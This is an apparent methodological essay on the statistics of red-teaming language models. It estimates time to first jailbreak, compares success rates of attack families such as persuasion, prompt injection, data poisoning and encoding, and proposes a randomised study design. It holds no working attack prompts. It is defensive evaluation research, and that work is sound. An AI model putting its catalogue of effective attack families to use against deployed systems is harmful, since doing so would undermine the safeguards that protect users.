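The automated judges were also less reliable in some domains than in others. Compared with human labels, they missed 11% of successful replies in cyber and 33% in biology. At a 33% miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The rate must have varied between candidates, since the same procedure found ten biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of a universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence of robustness than the same result in cyber would be. An analyst who fitted a hazard to each domain could estimate a lower one for biology because the judges missed more successes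 there, and wrongly attribute the difference to better defences.

The pool also gives a hint about dependence between causes of failure. Across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model, the success rates of the random and expert candidates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so domains that were weak against one set tended to be weak against the other. A shared frailty would produce this pattern. But both sets drew on the same library of techniques, and success rates for persuasion and prompt injection could be much less closely correlated.

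The other is balanced effort. Timm and colleagues spread each set of candidates roughly evenly over 23 core strategies, or about 43 random candidates per strategy. The number of successes for each strategy would therefore estimate its yield without correcting for how often the testers chose it. FAR.AI has redacted details of the successful jailbreaks, but established security researchers can request the full version. Most candidates combine a core strategy with other techniques, so the core strategy is only part of the cause.

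### One attempt on 54 models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers far more models at a far smaller budget. For each of 54 models, it gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons breaks the model. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

Despite the tracker's name, each figure is the incidence at a budget of one attempt. Incidence and pooled hazard are equal at the first attempt, because no session has failed yet, but they differ from the second attempt onwards. The published 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with different success rates over ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 13% of the time. If 1.4% of requests always worked and the rest never did, that rate would stay at 1.4%.

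The benchmark includes single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Separate figures would give two incidences per model, and 54 pairs would be enough to check whether models that are weak against one type of attack are also weak against the other.

### Success shares for seven attack families

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about sorting attacks by type. The researchers gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded, and the researchers labeled each one by hand with the attack families it used.

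The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The last divides the successes by 96 tester hours, assuming that all 48 students used their full two hours:

| Attack family | Conversations | Successes | Success share | Successes per tester hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% | 0.35 |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% | 1.09 |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% | 0.38 |
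| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% | 0.40 |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% | 0.77 |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% | 0.11 |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% | 0.14 |

Data poisoning has the highest success share, but impersonation produced three times as many successes per hour because students used it in half of all conversations. A developer needs the last column to predict which family will cause the next failure, but would start with the success share to find out which family works best when somebody tries it.

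Even for that purpose, the share is a crude measure. It ignores how long conversations take, so a family that takes 20 minutes per conversation would look as efficient as one with the same share that takes two minutes. The labels also overlap. Most conversations combined several families, so the successes in the table add up to 311, although only 185 conversations succeeded. A success that combined persuasion with impersonation, for example, is counted under both. Some successes also needed no technique, since the students succeeded in 6.4% of the 110 conversations in which they simply asked.

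The mix of tasks may explain part of the ranking. Giarrusso and colleagues set nine tasks, ranging from eliciting biased statements to extracting a secret word, and one of them had a success rate of 48%. Any family that students happened to favour on that task would look strong. The gap between the top and bottom families is also modest. It is barely statistically significant in a simple test that treats the conversations as independent, and that test overstates the significance because each student held many conversations and the comparison picks out the highest and lowest of seven families.

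The shares therefore give the proportion of conversations that succeeded when a family was present, for these students, tasks and model. They don't give a hazard or a cumulative incidence, because the paper reports no times and doesn't identify the first success in each session.

The underlying records might still support a competing-risks analysis. The researchers were able to count how many different students used a technique, so they must know who held each conversation. If they also kept timestamps, they could find the first success in each of the 48 sessions and the families that produced it. The students continued after succeeding, so the records could also show what would have been missed by stopping at the first failure.

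### One programme gives one first discovery per type

Those 48 sessions are valuable because they repeat the same search on the same model. Most developers have no comparable data. Suppose a developer runs a single red-teaming programme on a single model, and all the testers share what they find. They first succeed with persuasion on day 3, disguised text on day 8 and prompt injection on day 20.

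The developer now has three dates but only one for each attack type. If the hazard of persuasion is constant, a single discovery at time T gives an exact 95% interval of

0.025/T to 3.7/T

For persuasion, the range is 0.008 to 1.2 discoveries per day, so the average time to find such a failure could be anywhere from less than a day to nearly four months. We can't tell from one date whether the hazard rises or falls, or from one pair of dates whether persuasion and prompt injection tend to succeed in the same sessions.

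Adding testers doesn't solve this. A larger team will probably reach its first persuasion success sooner, but it will still have only one first success. Once the testers have shared that attack, later persuasion successes don't help much, because they measure how quickly people can reuse it. AISI's 10-minute timing has this problem on a larger scale, since the attack was public before the test began.

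The developer therefore needs repetition from somewhere else, and there are three places to find it.

Testers can work on the same model version in separate sessions, without sharing discoveries. Ten independent persuasion discoveries would reduce the ratio of the interval's upper limit to its lower limit from almost 150 to about 3.6. Comparing the sessions would also show how much testers differ. The results would apply only to that model version and to similar testers.

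A developer that tests every new version of a system gets a time to first discovered failure for each one. But each repair changes the system, so averaging the times from before and after it would not describe either version.

Testing many models can show whether those that fail quickly under persuasion also fail quickly under prompt injection, but not how much the time to first failure would vary if another team attacked the same model. Testers also learn from one model to the next, so the order of testing affects these times. In the FAR.AI data, two of the four models had no successful attacks, so they give only lower limits on the time to first failure.

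Gray Swan may already hold data that combine all three. Its tracker draws on 19 public red-teaming competitions and 8.5 million conversations. If the logs identify the tester, the model version, the attack type and the time of each attempt, an analyst could reconstruct each session and find the first success of each type. Without the tester's identity, the analyst could estimate only success rates, because they couldn't tell where one session ended and the next began.

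## A study that could tell the views apart

Participants in existing competitions decided what to attack and for how long, and no analysis of the logs can fully correct for this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which people could switch freely between models, and warns that a few skilled participants probably had an outsized influence on the results. To separate effort, skill and dependence between attack types, a red team has to control who tests what and when they stop. The design below is a proposal for doing so.

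The team freezes one model version, gives every session a budget of ten hours, and randomly assigns each session to one of three arms:

| Arm | Choice of attack | After the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Free | The session ends |
| Continue | Free | Testing goes on to ten hours |
| Timetable | Fixed hours for each attack type | Testing goes on to ten hours |

The stop arm gives cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidences for testers who choose their own attacks, but it can't give net probabilities without assuming independence. The continue arm shows when each type of attack would succeed if testers carried on, and what they do after a success. The timetable arm measures the yield of each type under a known amount of effort and shows whether the same sessions tend to be vulnerable to several types.

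Experiments of this kind are feasible with professionals. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed a study in which 139 red-teamers spent a day attacking a simulated computer network. The organisers randomly assigned them to four conditions, gave each person an identical copy of the network, and logged keystrokes and time on task. The analysis left out ten people whose sessions started late. A study of time to first failure could include such people and censor them when their shorter sessions ended.

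Testers shouldn't know in advance whether they are in the stop arm or the continue arm, or they may plan their time differently. Software can assign the arm at random when the first success is confirmed. The two arms are identical until then, so the analyst can combine their data up to that point. After that, the sessions that continue show what would have happened in those that stopped. Maor Lotan and colleagues propose a similar method for AI agents, in which an organisation continues a random selection of the runs that its employees have stopped and weights them to represent the rest.

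The instructions should otherwise match. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave one AI attacker 45 sets of instructions and ran 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined harm. Human testers may react less strongly, but there is no reason to risk other differences in the instructions affecting the results.

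### What independence predicts

In the running example, persuasion has a hazard of 0.10 per hour, disguised text 0.04 and prompt injection 0.01, and testers divide their time between them 50:40:10. The timetable keeps these shares in every two-hour block, with 60 minutes of persuasion, 48 of disguised text and 12 of prompt injection. The order within each block is random, so that no attack always falls when testers are tired. A real team would need a pilot study to learn the shares.

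If the attack types are independent, the net probabilities calculated earlier apply, and testers should find a disguised-text failure in 33.0% of timetabled sessions.

Now suppose instead that sessions differ in the same gamma-distributed frailty as in the earlier example, and that it multiplies all three hazards. The stop arm's results could be exactly the same. The chance of no failure in ten hours is exp(−1.5), or 0.223, and under this frailty it must equal 1/(1 + c), so c is 3.48. Disguised text contributes 4/15 of that, or 0.93, and its net probability is 1 − 1/1.93, or 48.1%. The predictions for the timetable arm are:

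| Attack type | Independence | Shared frailty |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Disguised text | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Prompt injection | 9.5% | 18.8% |

A result for disguised text near 48% or well below 33% would count against independence. The lower result might happen if the best persuaders are poor at disguising text.

A departure could also have other causes. The timetable might lower yields by forcing testers to abandon a promising attack. To check for this, the analyst can cut each timetabled log at its first success, estimate the net probability as if the types were independent, and compare it with the result from the full logs of the same sessions. A persuasion success might also teach the tester something useful for disguised text, which is harder to rule out because it would look much like frailty. Telling learning from frailty matters for predicting the effect of a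 repair, because after the repair no tester would have a persuasion success to learn from.

### How testers move their effort

The continue arm alone can't show whether the attack types are independent, because testers may change what they do after a success. Even if the types are independent, the results depend on how testers use the remaining time. If they drop persuasion once it has worked and split its time proportionally between the other two attacks, the hazard of disguised text doubles to 0.08, and they find a disguised-text failure in 41.6% of sessions. If they spend all the remaining time on persuasion, they find one in 21.5%. Comparing the continue and timetable arms, along with the hours logged for each attack, shows how testers actually reallocate their time.

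There is a little evidence that success narrows the search. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker's prompts for the same goal became 37% to 39% less varied by round 12, while its success rate ended above its starting level. Part of the drop in variety reflected changes in prompt length, and the experiment had only three runs. Human testers may well widen their search instead, moving on once they have something to report.

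### Why a disguised-text-only arm would not do

Asking some testers to use only disguised text would be a simpler way to prevent other discoveries from interrupting them, but it would also raise the share of time they spend on it from 40% to 100%. The hazard would rise from 0.04 to 0.10, and they would find a failure in 63.2% of sessions even if the types were independent. Comparing that with 33.0% would make a difference in effort look like dependence.

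Cutting these sessions to four hours would bring the prediction back to 33.0%, but only if four consecutive hours are as productive as four hours spread over ten. Since nobody in this arm would try persuasion, the team still couldn't tell whether the same sessions are vulnerable to both.

### How many sessions

Suppose the team also wants to know whether an attack type has twice the hazard in one arm as in another. Tai, Wee and Machin (2011), in *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints*, use Schoenfeld's formula to size this kind of comparison:

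events = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (p(1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to 80% power, p is the share of sessions in one arm, and HR is the hazard ratio. With equal arms and a ratio of 2, the formula gives about 66 first failures of the type in question. Dividing by the type's average incidence across the two arms gives the total number of sessions:

| Attack type | Average incidence | Sessions needed |
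|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 51.8% | 130 |
| Disguised text | 20.7% | 320 |
| Prompt injection | 5.2% | 1,270 |

The number of sessions needed depends on the average incidence across the two arms. If 5.2% is the incidence in the arm with the lower hazard, doubling the hazard in the other arm raises the average to 7.6%, and 870 sessions are enough.

Letting testers continue past other discoveries also cuts the number of sessions from 1,270 to about 690, because they find a prompt injection in 9.5% of sessions instead of 5.2%. It doesn't reduce the total labour, because at 0.01 failures per hour, finding 66 failures takes at least 6,600 hours however the team divides those hours into sessions. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven expert red-teamers worked 144 hours for about $20,000, or $139 an hour. At that rate, the comparison would cost about $92,000 for persuasion and $920,000 for prompt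 injection.

The test of independence for disguised text is cheaper. Distinguishing 33.0% from 48.1% with 80% power takes about 150 sessions per arm, allowing for sampling error in both the prediction and the result. Stop-arm sessions last 5.2 hours on average, so the three arms take about 3,800 hours and cost a little over $500,000.

In an earlier, smaller experiment, reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 red-teamers attacked OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of thinking time until they had 20 successes at each. The levels came in random order, and the red-teamers did not know which one they were attacking. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, a ratio of 2.05. With only 40 successes across those two levels, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 3.8, even if every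 attempt was independent.

These sample sizes assume a different tester for each session. If the same people return, their sessions resemble each other, and the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of sessions per tester and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between testers. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) found a share of 0.255 for how often participants used different hacking techniques. With three sessions per tester, that would multiply the sample by 1.51, from 150 to about 227 per arm. Technique counts aren't discovery times, so this is only a rough guide. The formula also assumes that each tester stays in one arm. Spreading a tester's sessions over the arms would largely cancel out differences in skill, but someone who has already broken a frozen model can reuse the attack in minutes. One session per tester is the safest rule.

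Ten hours is also a long time to spend attacking a chatbot. Participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) found 45-minute sessions mentally demanding and emotionally taxing. Five two-hour sittings would be more realistic, with the clock stopped between them and a rule against working on the attacks at home.

### If nobody finds a prompt injection

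If prompt injection has a constant hazard of h per hour, the chance of finding no prompt injection failures in 600 hours is exp(−600h). This falls to 5% when h is 3.0/600, so a team that finds none can put a 95% upper bound of about 0.005 per hour on the hazard, a result known as the "rule of three". *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows other confidence levels. At 99%, the bound is 4.6/600, or about 0.008 per hour.

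The bound on the yield is much weaker. Only a tenth of the timetable goes to prompt injection, so 600 hours of sessions include 60 hours of attempts, and the yield could be as high as 0.05 per hour of attempts.

The testers must also be able to find prompt injections. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a result with no failures is evidence of safety only to the extent that the same procedure would have found failures in a less safe model. A team with no skill at prompt injection would find no such failures in any model. A few extra sessions on an older version with a known weakness would show whether these testers can find it. Even with capable testers, a clean result is weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harmful reply, the odds that the failure rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 fall by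 only 23%.

### What to add to the log

The minimal log had one row per session. This study needs a new row whenever the tester changes attack. Session 2 might look like this if it had continued to ten hours:

| Session | Tester | Attack type | From | To | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T07 | Disguised text | 0:00 | 0:40 | Tester switched |
| 2 | T07 | Persuasion | 0:40 | 2:00 | Success |
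| 2 | T07 | Prompt injection | 2:00 | 4:00 | Success |
| 2 | T07 | Disguised text | 4:00 | 10:00 | Budget used |

The times give the effort share before and after each discovery. The reason for stopping separates a used-up budget from a tester who gave up or lost access to the model. The tester's identity lets the analyst account for repeated sessions by the same person. *Semiparametric marginal regression for clustered competing risks data* (Zhou, Bakoyannis and colleagues, 2022) shows that ignoring such clusters leads to invalid conclusions, especially when a cluster's size is related to its outcomes. If the most successful testers volunteer for the most sessions, an ordinary analysis mainly describes them. Zhou and colleagues weight each observation by the inverse of its cluster's size, so that a tester with ten sessions counts as much as a tester with one.

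### Mislabelled failures

Mislabelling a failure biases the hazards of two failure types. *Semiparametric Regression for Misclassified Competing Risks Data* (Balanos, Yiannoutsos and colleagues, 2026) models the observed hazard of each type as a mixture of the true ones. If labellers record 10% of persuasion successes as disguised text, the observed hazard of persuasion falls from 0.10 to 0.09, and that of disguised text rises from 0.04 to 0.05. The same mistake can make a filter appear to reduce a type of failure it doesn't affect. If a filter halves the true hazard of persuasion and leaves that of disguised text unchanged, the observed hazard of disguised text still falls from 0.05 to 0.045.

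When the error rates are known, the analyst can undo the damage. Bakoyannis and Yiannoutsos (2015), in *Impact of and Correction for Outcome Misclassification in Cumulative Incidence Estimation*, give a formula for two types. Let a be the share of disguised-text successes labelled as persuasion, and b the share of persuasion successes labelled as disguised text. The true incidence of disguised text is

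F_D = ((1 − b) × observed F_D − b × observed F_P) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, a is 0 and b is 0.10. The observed incidences are 25.9% for disguised text and 46.6% for persuasion, and the formula returns the correct 20.7%. The formula assumes that sessions with no recorded failure really had none, so it can't correct for failures that a judge missed altogether.

Those errors can be large. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 replies from two models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable than Llama 2, another rated it as less vulnerable, and a human annotator found little difference. In the stop arm, a single false alarm would end a session, so a person should confirm each success before the software stops the clock.

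With 150 sessions per arm, the red team would have only about 430 first successes to label, so two people could check every label by hand without knowing which arm it came from. By contrast, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, had a language model sort the stated reasons for 14,025 early endings and could audit only 200 of them. The two checkers would also need to check a sample of the replies that the judge rejected, to estimate how many successes it missed. If they can't agree on a success's type, the analyst can split it between types according to each type's probability, as *Vaccine sieve analysis on deep sequencing data using competing risks Cox regression* (2025) does for infections by different variants of a virus.

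### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the first session, the team should publish its plan:

1. Define the attack types, with a rule for attacks that combine them and a separate category for joint discoveries.
2. Make the main result the share of timetabled sessions that find a disguised-text failure by hour ten. Compare it with the prediction from first failures in the stop and continue arms, after adjusting for the hours that testers actually spent on each attack.
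3. Calculate the margin of error by resampling testers, not sessions, if anyone takes part more than once.
4. Fit a Cox model to each cause-specific hazard, and report every type, including those with no clear difference.
5. For prompt injection, report an interval or an upper bound, and don't treat a non-significant result as evidence of independence.

Tai and colleagues also recommend choosing between cause-specific and Fine–Gray models before the trial. In their cancer example, the cause-specific analysis needed 209 patients and the Fine–Gray analysis 274. Both required 45 events, but they assumed different proportions of patients would have one. A red team could similarly make its study appear to need fewer sessions by assuming higher incidences, so the plan should state the assumed incidences along with the number of sessions.
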